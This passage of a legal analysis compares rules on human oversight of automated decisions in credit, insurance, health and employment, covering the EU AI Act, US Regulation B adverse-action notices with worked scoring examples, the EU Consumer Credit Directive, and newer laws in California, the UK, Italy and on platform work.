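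Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat Article 14's provision on automation bias as a duty to notify, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a provider that never checks whether its warnings work cannot know whether oversight is effective. They also argue that deployers share the duty. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, but they argue that the "competence, training and authority" it requires should include understanding it, since lawmakers thought the danger important enough to name in Article 14. This is a reasonable reading of the two articles together, though deployers facing large fines would probably dispute it.

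Even if the duty is clear, a breach is hard to prove. One bad decision rarely shows that someone relied too much on a machine, since people make mistakes for many reasons. Psychologists detect this bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, but repeating a bank's work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on experts who examine the working conditions, such as what the overseers knew about the bias and how quickly they made each decision.

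An expert may also need to know what the right decision would have been. In the paper's hiring example, the provider promises that the software will select each group at a rate of at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. The software invites four of ten men and three of ten women to an interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's standard. The employer might still judge the result fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed percentages. If people cannot agree that the output was wrong, it is difficult to show that the overseer was wrong to accept it.

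A provider worried about automation bias could also err in the opposite direction and design its system to make people doubt every output. Overseers would then reject good recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that these errors would harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. For example, a suspicious employee might refuse an applicant whom the software had rightly approved.

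The difficulty of proving automation bias matters most to people who want to show that it affected their own case. A regulator enforcing Article 26 has an easier task because it can ask for training records, staffing plans and the number of cases each overseer handled, without having to establish what the overseers were thinking. The general duty to assign competent people and give them enough support may therefore do more to counter automation bias than the paragraph that names it.

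### The unfinished standard

Providers still have to work out what "effective" oversight means for their own products. A harmonised standard, which is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would help them. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

The standard for Article 14, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. In March 2026 its title was "Transparency and human oversight", according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute. By August the title was just "Human oversight" in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German institute's entry, which gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies in charge, have decided that AI standards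 can skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry has a positive result. They would then address the comments in the next version. If they skip the vote on prEN 18229-3, providers will get the standard sooner, but it may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies, and ideally to bind deployers too. The draft may not bind them, though. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary from a project that tracks technical standards, says the draft is meant mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and is not specific to any sector. A bank or hospital may therefore not find out from it how many cases one overseer can handle. The Commission also plans guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, which could address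 deployers directly.

### Which uses in finance and health are high-risk?

An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product under EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and some kinds of insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the list.

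| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring people who apply for a mortgage or consumer loan | Yes | Annex III lists credit scoring |
| Scoring a company that applies for a loan | No | The borrower is not a natural person |
| Detecting forged income statements | No | Annex III exempts the detection of financial fraud |
| Deciding whether to offer someone life or health insurance, and at what price | Yes | Annex III lists both tasks |
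| Checking whether a health insurance claim is valid | No | The Commission treats claims as separate from risk assessment and pricing |
| Flagging applications for sickness benefit for a fraud check | Yes | The flag affects access to a public benefit |
| Deciding which emergency patients to treat first | Yes | Annex III lists emergency triage |
| Diagnosing disease with a medical device that needs an independent assessment | Yes | Article 6(1) |

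Some of these distinctions are hard to defend. The Commission classifies a tool as high-risk even if it only flags applications for sickness benefits, because a flag can delay or block a payment. But it leaves out software that a private health insurer uses to check whether to pay for treatment, although the patient may have just as much at stake. On that reading, Annex III probably also excludes software for utilization review (assessing whether a treatment is medically necessary), which California's SB 1120 regulates.

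The draft also excludes systems that score people only for premium credit cards or for special loans such as holiday loans, because the Commission doesn't consider these essential services. The Annex III entry on credit scoring doesn't contain this limit. The Commission infers it from the heading of that part of the annex and from a recital, so a court might disagree. The exclusion will help few lenders, since a system that scores people for both holiday loans and mortgages is high-risk.

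Banks also use models to calculate how much capital they must hold. A model that serves only this purpose is outside Annex III, but it becomes high-risk if the bank uses it to score applicants as well. The Commission accepts that a bank may run two separate systems, one for capital and one for scoring, even if one feeds into the other.

Article 6(3) lets providers exempt some Annex III systems from the high-risk requirements. A system qualifies if its provider intends it to perform a narrow procedural task; to improve work that a person has already finished; to detect patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or to do preparatory work for an assessment. This exemption, which lawyers often call the filter, doesn't apply to medical devices and other products under Article 6(1). The provider decides whether its system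 qualifies, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and an authority can fine it for misclassifying the system to avoid the rules.

The Commission illustrates the filter with chatbots for officials who handle applications for benefits. If a chatbot only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, and the official has to review them, its provider can use the filter. A chatbot that gives legal answers tailored to the applicant's case is high-risk, because the answers influence the result. Any system that recommends an outcome is also high-risk for this reason.

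No provider can use the filter to exempt a system that profiles people. Credit scoring is profiling, so credit-scoring systems are in practice always high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier think the filter is too generous for other systems. An official may rely too heavily on software that is only supposed to support them, and the Act's rule on automation bias does not apply if the provider has exempted the software.

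#### Human involvement and agents

Under the Commission's draft, a provider can't escape the rules by requiring an employee to confirm every score. Human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so it has no effect on whether the system falls within Annex III. It can support a claim under the filter, for instance if the software polishes work that an official has already finished, but adding a human to the process isn't enough to make the system low-risk. This makes sense because a provider could otherwise avoid the duty to make human oversight effective by promising human oversight.

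The Commission takes a similar approach to agents, meaning AI systems that carry out linked steps with little supervision. Suppose one agent collects an applicant's bank statements, another summarises them and a third proposes an answer. The agents that collect and summarise might qualify for the filter on their own. But if the three together materially influence the decision, the Commission would treat them as one high-risk system. The draft deals only with classification, so it does not cover how a person should oversee such a chain while it runs.

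General-purpose chatbots and agents can also fall under the high-risk rules. If a provider presents its product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the product's intended purpose. Excluding such uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising shows a loan officer using the product to assess applicants. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion of the scope" of the high-risk requirements.

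The guidelines the Commission published on 19 May 2026 are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy, says the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December. Authorities are likely to start from the Commission's reading, but only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

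### The new dates and older systems

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because the standards were late and many countries had not yet set up enforcement authorities.

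The rules for medical devices may change again before they start to apply. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it can then limit the Act's requirements for the systems concerned. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital's duties as a deployer would stay the same.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market on the relevant starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The July amendment clarified that this grace period covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that has lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can go on selling identical copies. A bank could therefore buy a scoring system in 2030, and neither the bank nor the supplier would have to make it comply with Articles 14 and 26.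 Public authorities and their suppliers, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the system's design has not changed.

The grace period gives providers a reason to release products before December 2027 and then leave them unchanged. It may be shorter for credit scoring, because lenders tend to update their models as the economy changes. Its length depends on what counts as a significant change. A recital equates this with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by whether the provider planned the change in its original conformity assessment. Older systems never had such an assessment, so the definition is hard to apply to them. For scoring models tied to a bank's capital calculations, the Commission suggests using financial law's definition of a material change.

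### A bank buys a scoring system

Suppose a company releases a new credit-scoring system in March 2028, and a bank buys it to assess consumer loan applications. The company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The grace period doesn't apply.

| Stage | The supplier | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Classifies the system as high-risk, builds the oversight tools, writes the instructions, assesses the system's conformity and registers it | Assesses the effects on applicants' fundamental rights, and selects and trains the overseers |
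| Everyday use | Collects and analyses data on how the system performs | Follows the instructions, checks the data it feeds in, monitors the system, keeps the logs and tells applicants about the software |
| A serious fault | Corrects, disables or withdraws the system and informs the authorities | Suspends use and informs the supplier and the authority |
| An applicant asks for reasons | Has already given the bank the information it needs to interpret the score | Explains the role of the score and the main elements of the decision |

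The software might treat a short credit history as a bad one and refuse most people who have recently arrived in the country. If the supplier's screen shows the reasons for each score, and the bank gives its employees time to read them, somebody may spot the pattern within weeks. The bank then suspends the system and the supplier corrects it. If the screen shows only a number, the employees have little chance of spotting the pattern, and the supplier has probably breached Article 14. If the screen shows the reasons but the employees have only forty seconds per file, the bank is mainly at fault under Article 26. Both companies can be at fault, and each will have an incentive to blame the other.

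The bank takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the system it bought, modifies that system substantially, or scores applicants by adapting a general-purpose chatbot that wasn't classified as high-risk. The chatbot's developer must normally help by handing over technical documentation and describing known weaknesses. However, the July 2026 amendment confirms that the developer does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank would then have to show that people can effectively oversee a model it may know little about.

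The bank could also buy only the scores, from a credit agency like SCHUFA. In the Commission's draft, the agency that runs the scoring system is its deployer, and the system is high-risk even though somebody else makes the lending decision. The draft doesn't settle whether the bank is also a deployer. If the bank isn't, only the agency has to appoint competent overseers, though its staff never see the loan application, and Article 26 doesn't cover the bank's own employees.

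## What must a lender do when software refuses credit?

In the United States, a lender whose software refuses a loan must notify the applicant and either give the main reasons or say how to get them. Two federal laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), impose these duties. Neither requires a person to make or review the decision. A 2023 EU directive, by contrast, lets consumers ask for human intervention.

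### The American notice

The ECOA bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, religion, sex and age. The duty to give reasons supports the ban, because a lender that has to name its reasons will find it harder to hide an illegal one. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes and interprets. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* contains the rules on notices and the official commentary on them. The deadline depends on what the lender did:

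| The lender's action | Deadline for the notice |
|---|---|
| Refuses a complete application | 30 days after receiving it |
| Refuses an incomplete application | 30 days after the refusal |
| Closes an existing account or worsens its terms | 30 days after doing so |
| Offers different terms, which the applicant doesn't take up | 90 days after telling the applicant of the offer |

An application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers. If something is missing, the lender can write to the applicant within 30 days, list what it needs and set a reasonable deadline. But if it had enough information to decide and refused for another reason, it must give that reason rather than cite a missing document.

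A lender must normally give a consumer the notice in writing. The notice has to include the decision, the lender's name and address, a summary of the ban on discrimination and the name of the federal agency that enforces it. The lender can either list its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. If the applicant asks, the lender must answer within 30 days. Both options come from the Act, as the Federal Reserve Board (2011) explained when the CFPB was about to take over Regulation B. The second option saves a lender little if software writes its letters, and applicants who don't ask never learn the reasons.

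Regulation B also protects businesses that apply for credit. Those with revenues of up to $1 million have nearly the same rights as consumers, while larger ones must ask for the reasons in writing. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year can give all its notices orally.

The commentary expressly covers systems that automatically refuse credit when, for example, an applicant has declared bankruptcy. The lender's only extra duty in that case is to name the bankruptcy as the reason.

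If the lender relied at least partly on outside information, such as a credit report, the FCRA also requires it to tell the applicant so and identify the company that supplied the report. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant). The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. The credit agency must investigate, but the lender doesn't have to reopen the application even if the agency corrects the report.

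The applicant's rights depend on where the lender got its data, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out for rental history. A lender that finds late rent payments in a consumer report must name the company that supplied the report, but a lender that finds them in bank statements the applicant uploaded has no outside source to name.

An FCRA notice can't replace the reasons that the ECOA requires. If a lender refuses credit because of something in a credit report, it must say what that was, such as unpaid debts, and not just that it used the report. Listing the key factors behind the credit score isn't enough either, because they explain why the score was low, and the lender may have refused for another reason, such as the applicant's income.

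### What counts as a specific reason

Regulation B requires the lender to give specific "principal" reasons for refusing credit. A lender may not simply refer to its internal policies or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. It doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, though according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

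The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess what that means, but an applicant who reads "age of automobile" may not know whether the car was too old or too new. The CJEU required a considerably fuller explanation in Dun & Bradstreet.

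Adding a person to the process can change which reasons the lender must give. Many lenders let software refuse the lowest scores and send borderline cases to staff. If the software refuses an applicant, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If the application passes the software and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the employee actually reviewed, even if the software scored the same factors. If an employee refuses a borderline case, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the review. A lender that employs reviewers therefore needs a record of what they looked at. If they only click to confirm the software's refusals, the lender has no reasons from human review to give.

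### From a score to a list of reasons

Suppose a lender's software awards points for four factors and refuses anyone who scores below 200. Ana scores 160. Every factor earned her some points, so the lender can identify what lowered her score only by comparing her with other applicants. The commentary describes two acceptable comparisons, one with the average for applicants who just passed and the other with the average for all applicants. In either case, a factor's contribution to the shortfall is the average points for that factor minus Ana's.

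| Factor | Ana | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 48 | 8 | 70 | 30 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 25 | 48 | 23 | 52 | 27 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 49 | 14 | 50 | 15 |
| Income compared with the loan | 60 | 57 | −3 | 58 | −2 |
| Total | 160 | 202 | 42 | 230 | 70 |

For the second factor, the software starts at 100 points and deducts one for each percent of an applicant's credit limits in use. Ana is using 75%, so she gets 25 points. Applicants who just passed use 52% on average, so they average 48 points. This 23-point difference is more than half of Ana's total shortfall of 42 points.

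If the lender gives two reasons, the first comparison produces "share of credit limits in use" and "length of credit history". The second produces "payment record" and "share of credit limits in use". Ana's payment record ranks first in the second comparison but only third in the first, because people who only just pass tend to have poor payment records too. Regulation B allows both methods, so two lenders could lawfully send Ana different letters about the same score. With three reasons, both letters in this example would list the same ones in a different order. Neither letter mentions income because Ana did better on it than the applicants she was compared with in either method.

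Neither letter would tell Ana how to get the loan. She is 40 points below the pass mark and could gain them by cutting her use of her available credit from 75% to 35%. The CJEU suggested giving this kind of information in Dun & Bradstreet, but Regulation B doesn't require it.

### Models without separate points

The calculation works because the points for each factor don't depend on the other factors, but in many machine-learning models they do. Suppose a model deducts 40 points from applicants who have both a short credit history and high credit use, but deducts nothing for either alone. If the lender replaces Ana's credit history with the reference applicant's, she gets all 40 points back. The same happens if the lender replaces her credit use instead. Each factor therefore seems to account for all 40 points, and the two together for 80, although she lost only 40.

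A common remedy is to calculate Shapley values, which come from game theory. The lender changes Ana's factors to the reference values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the points each factor adds. If the lender changes credit use first, that adds 40 points, and changing credit history then adds nothing. In the opposite order, credit history adds the 40 points and credit use adds nothing. Each factor therefore averages 20 points, which gives the correct total of 40.

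But the even split comes from the method, and a lender could just as reasonably tell Ana that the combination was the problem. The method also mixes real and reference values, which can create people who couldn't exist, such as someone with a two-year credit history and a ten-year-old credit card. The model's scores for such people may mean little. With hundreds of factors, there are too many orders to try, so lenders usually have to estimate.

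The commentary allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two comparisons. Both comparisons require a separate score for each factor, so it isn't clear what a lender should compare its results with when its model doesn't produce such scores. A lender can avoid the problem by choosing a model that scores each factor separately, or it can test whether its explanations match how the model behaves when the data change. Neither Regulation B nor its commentary sets a minimum accuracy for such tests.

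### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

In May 2022 the CFPB issued a circular, a document meant to guide the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. It stated that lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, even if they use complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a law firm's summary, this duty applies even when a model is so opaque that the lender can't accurately identify the reasons. The circular also warned that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is.

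In September 2023, the CFPB issued a second circular, about the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample letters. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) states that lenders that use AI may not rely on the checklist if its reasons don't accurately reflect why they refused credit. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what they bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

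The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents. The CFPB gave three general reasons: it wanted to issue guidance only when that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement and so needed less guidance, and nobody was entitled to rely on non-binding documents. It did not criticise either circular specifically, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

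The main argument of the 2022 circular still holds after its withdrawal, because Regulation B and its commentary require specific and accurate reasons, with no exception for complex models. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. The CFPB, however, has said it will limit its own enforcement work to what statutes require. Other federal regulators and the states can still act, and applicants can sue for their losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But few refused applicants are likely to know enough about a lender's model to show that the stated reasons were wrong.

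### What changed in Regulation B in 2026

The CFPB amended Regulation B twice in 2026, but the changes it lists in *12 CFR Part 1002* include none to the rules on notices. The first amendment, issued on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removed the "effects test". Under that test, a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its effects, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The CFPB now maintains that the ECOA doesn't recognise effects-based claims.

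This makes the reasons less useful to some applicants. If a letter gave "time in current job" as a reason before July, women who had recently returned to work after raising children could have argued under Regulation B that the factor excluded them disproportionately and without good cause. Under the amended regulation, they would get the same letter but would have to show that the lender meant to discriminate. Such factors remain a concern, and in November the Federal Reserve warned that employment and rental records can act as proxies that lead to unfair lending, PYMNTS reports.

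Opponents have challenged the April rule in two courts. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington, D.C., in May but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026), the parties will continue to file arguments until 12 January 2027, and lenders must follow the rule unless the court sets it aside. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed in that state on 29 October.

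The CFPB's second amendment, of 1 May, changes what lenders must report about small-business loans, and they will no longer have to report why they refused them. A business that is refused a loan still has the right to be told why, but researchers and regulators will find it harder to see whether lenders refuse some kinds of business more often than others for particular reasons.

States can require more than federal law does. From 1 January 2027, for example, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers the data behind a refusal and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

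### The European right to human intervention

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, Directive 2023/2225, covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not loans to buy land or buildings. Its recitals justify a right to human intervention by the high stakes of credit scoring, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk use. Under Article 18(8), in the text published by the Council of the EU, a consumer can obtain human intervention from the lender whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can:

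- obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- express their own point of view
- request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision

Article 18(8) describes these three items as parts of "human intervention", and Article 18(9) calls them together a "right to human assessment". None of the items itself mentions a human reviewer, but a lender that simply ran the software again would have trouble persuading a court that a second automated score was enough.

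The right is broader than the one in Article 22(3) of the GDPR because it applies if the assessment "involves" automated processing. The bank can't avoid a review by pointing to an employee who approved the refusal, and the consumer doesn't have to prove how much that employee relied on the score, which was the difficulty in the SCHUFA case. Article 18(8) also covers decisions other than refusals, so someone who received a smaller loan than they wanted can ask for a review.

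When a lender refuses an application, it must tell the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must say so and inform the consumer of the right to human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. If it refused because of a credit database search, it must disclose, free of charge, the result, details of the database and the categories of data it considered. Lenders may not use health data or information from social networks in the assessment, or base it only on credit history.

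A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the obligations, and under the recitals a review need not lead to a loan. An employee who wants to reverse a refusal therefore needs new information or a good reason to think the first assessment was wrong.

Member states had to pass laws implementing the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). A directive binds governments and does not by itself create duties for a private bank, so a lender that operates in several countries has to check the law in each of them. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a refused applicant can't enforce Article 18 directly against the bank.

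#### Talking to a person instead of a chatbot

Directive 2023/2673, on financial services bought at a distance, contains another right to human intervention. National laws had to apply it from 19 June 2026. According to a summary by the European Parliament, if a company uses an online tool such as a chatbot or robo-adviser (software that gives financial advice), the customer can ask for a person to help them understand how the proposed contract would affect their finances. Customers can normally ask before signing the contract. According to a note from the Council of the EU, customers of fully automated tools can also ask after signing in justified cases.

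This person explains a contract and has no duty to reconsider a refusal. A customer might ask a member of staff what happens to an investment if they withdraw their money early. More specific EU laws with their own rules on explanations also take precedence over the directive, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes, so it will probably matter less for ordinary consumer loans than for products that no such law covers. Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive is much more useful to somebody whom software has refused a loan.

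### The same refusal in both systems

Suppose Ana applies online for two loans, one for $15,000 from an American lender and one for €15,000 from a bank in an EU country that has implemented the Consumer Credit Directive. Both lenders use the same software and data from a credit agency, and both refuse her with a score of 160. The European bank must qualify for an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR if no employee had a meaningful part in the refusal.

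| | United States (federal rules) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of refusal | Within 30 days of a complete application | Without delay |
| Mention of automated processing | Not required | Required |
| Reasons | In the notice, or on request | Explanation on request |
| Outside data | Name of the agency, the credit score and its key factors | Result of the search, details of the database and categories of data |
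| Chance to state her view | Not required | On request |
| Review by a person | Not required | On request |

Ana may learn more from an American lender's first letter than from a European bank's. Many American lenders state their reasons in the notice, whereas the directive lets a bank wait until she asks for an explanation. If she never asks, she may know that software was involved but not that her use of credit was the main reason for the refusal.

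The difference grows if Ana has something to add. She might have charged a work trip to her credit card and since been repaid by her employer, so that she now uses 30% of her credit limits instead of 75%. The credit report was accurate on the day of the refusal, so in the United States she has nothing to dispute. She can apply again once the agency updates its data, but she would have to work out from the words "share of credit limits in use" that the repayment would help. The lender can listen to her, but federal law doesn't require it to.

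In the EU, Ana can send the bank her latest card statement and ask for a review. With the new figure, the same software would give her 205 points, enough to pass. The employee reviewing her case can then enter that figure and approve the loan if there is no other reason to refuse it, but will refuse her again if they only look up the old score. The directive sets no deadline for the review and doesn't specify how much training or authority the employee must have.

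## How do newer national and state laws define the human reviewer?

Newer laws in California, Colorado, the United Kingdom and Italy, and an EU directive on app-based work, are more specific about the human reviewer than the Consumer Credit Directive is. Most of them cover employment, so their differences are easier to see in a dismissal than in a loan decision.

Suppose a warehouse uses software to score how fast its workers scan parcels. Ben's scanner breaks, he borrows a slow one for two weeks, and his score drops so far that the software recommends dismissing him. A supervisor who looks only at the score will agree, but one who reads the repair log or talks to Ben probably won't. The laws differ on whether the supervisor has to look beyond the score, whether that must happen before Ben loses his job, and what the consequences are if nobody does it.

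### Human involvement as a way out of the rules

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making cover significant decisions about employment, housing, education, healthcare and financial services. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The regulations apply only to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. According to the National Law Review, this means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

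A click isn't enough to count as involvement. Thompson Coburn's *California's ADMT Rules Under the CCPA*, a law firm's guide, lists three conditions. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

If Ben's supervisor meets all three conditions, the warehouse falls outside these rules. A supervisor who has the power to keep Ben but reads only the score fails the second condition. But the condition doesn't specify which records to check, and a supervisor who has never heard about the broken scanner has no obvious reason to open the repair log.

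This gives companies a good reason to pay for real reviewers, who save them the cost of notices and opt-outs, but also a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. The company is the first to judge whether its reviewers qualify. If it decides that they do, the regulations don't require it to tell Ben about the software, so he is unlikely to question that judgment.

A business without qualifying reviewers must explain the technology to people before using it and normally let them opt out, according to Mondaq's *California Leads The Way In Consumer-Facing AI Regulation*. If someone opts out, the business must make the decision another way. It can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human who can overturn the result. That reviewer must have the understanding and authority required by the definition, and must also consider whatever the person submits. Legal 500's *Automated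 Decisions* (2026) mentions narrower exceptions for certain hiring and employment decisions.

Unlike an ordinary review, the appeal lets Ben send in the repair log himself, but by then he has already lost his job. Most businesses will presumably choose appeals over opt-outs, since they can keep automating every first decision and only some people will appeal.

The regulations also cover fewer organisations than the list of decisions suggests. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that many automated systems may fall outside them because the underlying privacy law has a limited scope. That law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, so the regulations will not cover many bank loans.

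#### The United Kingdom

The UK makes a similar distinction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how much the decision depended on profiling. Ben's score is a profile of his performance, so the more the supervisor relied on it, the weaker the warehouse's claim that a person was meaningfully involved.

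Article 22B keeps a ban only for some decisions. Software may not by itself make a significant decision based even partly on sensitive data, such as health data, unless the person has explicitly consented or the decision meets strict conditions of necessity and public interest. The article also bars organisations from making such decisions based on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for purposes such as preventing crime.

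Article 22C permits all other decisions but requires safeguards. The organisation must inform people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Article 22D lets a government minister add to these safeguards by regulation and specify when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful.

Before the change, the warehouse would have had to qualify for one of Article 22's three exceptions to let software dismiss Ben without human involvement. Now it needs only an ordinary legal basis for using his data, such as its legitimate interests. British employment law, which requires a fair procedure for many dismissals, may still prevent the dismissal. If the score also counts sick days, it uses health data, and the ban on fully automated decisions still applies. An employer that wants to automate dismissals in the UK therefore has to know exactly what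 goes into the score.

One argument for the British approach is that a general ban makes organisations assign people to review decisions where they add little, whereas a right to intervention directs human effort to disputed cases. But that right relies on workers noticing errors. Ben knows about his scanner and will probably complain, but a worker whose score is low because the software mixed up two staff numbers may just believe the score.

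The Act doesn't specify what "meaningful" requires, apart from the point about profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its guidance on the old Article 22 that reviewers had to weigh up and interpret the software's recommendation, consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. These requirements are close to California's three conditions, but they are guidance, not law. The regulator put the guidance under review when the Act passed, so organisations need the latest version. A minister could also depart from the guidance under Article 22D with Parliament's approval, either to rule out token checks in all cases or to accept fairly light ones.

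### Dismissals that a person must decide

California has gone further for decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review, the law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. A human reviewer must evaluate the decision and corroborate it with other information, such as personnel records, performance evaluations or peer reviews.

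Corroboration is a stricter test than the analysis that California's privacy regulations require. Under those regulations, Ben's supervisor could approve the dismissal after analysing the score carefully and finding it plausible. SB 947 also requires the supervisor to have other evidence supporting the dismissal, which may not exist if Ben's evaluations are good and his colleagues praise him.

An employer also may not use an output that the reviewer cannot independently verify. This could rule out some kinds of software for dismissals. A supervisor can check a claim that Ben scanned 40 parcels an hour, but it is hard to see how anyone could check a prediction that he will become less productive next year.

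The corroboration requirement has two weaknesses. A reviewer whose job is to find corroboration may stop as soon as they have found some, and most personnel files contain at least one complaint. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", which is closer to what Ben needs, although its stated product was still "corroborating or supporting information". The requirement also applies only where the system was the "primary evaluator", according to California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), so an employer might argue that the score was just one of several things the supervisor considered. Employees must at least be told that a system played a part, and they can ask for a description of their own data that it used.

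#### Italy

Italy's Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026, in effect since 23 October, has the harshest consequence for employers. Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026) summarises Article 41, under which an employer that uses AI may not base final decisions on hiring, dismissal, changes to employment, discipline or performance assessment solely on automated processing. A person must make an "effective and independent" decision, or the employer's decision is void.

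This would help Ben far more than a fine on the warehouse, because in Italian law a void dismissal normally entitles the worker to reinstatement and back pay. It also gives the employer a reason to avoid a sham review even when no regulator has time to investigate. Ben still has to show that the supervisor's decision wasn't effective or independent. The decree helps him a little by entitling him to an explanation of how far the AI contributed to the decision and which main parameters it used. The employer must involve a person in giving that explanation.

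Employees cannot waive the requirement, even by consenting, so the GDPR's exception for explicit consent doesn't help an Italian employer here.

The decree excludes recruitment and the selection of candidates, even where software stops someone from reaching the next stage. A person must make the final decision to hire, but Article 41 lets software reject all the other applicants. The exclusion presumably spares employers from reading every application, but it covers the stage at which software makes the most decisions and applicants know least about the reasons. The GDPR still applies to those rejections, and an Italian decree can't remove its protection, but an applicant who relies on the GDPR doesn't benefit from the rule that the decision is void.

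#### Work through apps

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery and ride services. Under Article 10(5), a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule protects self-employed workers as well as employees. It matters because blocking a courier's account cuts off their income immediately, without a dismissal in the legal sense.

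Article 10(5) doesn't define how closely the human reviewer must examine a case, but other parts of the directive require platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems, and platforms may not punish them for doing so. This protection is sensible because a supervisor who fears a bad appraisal for every override will soon stop making them. No other law in this group protects the reviewer's job so directly, although a draft in Colorado came close.

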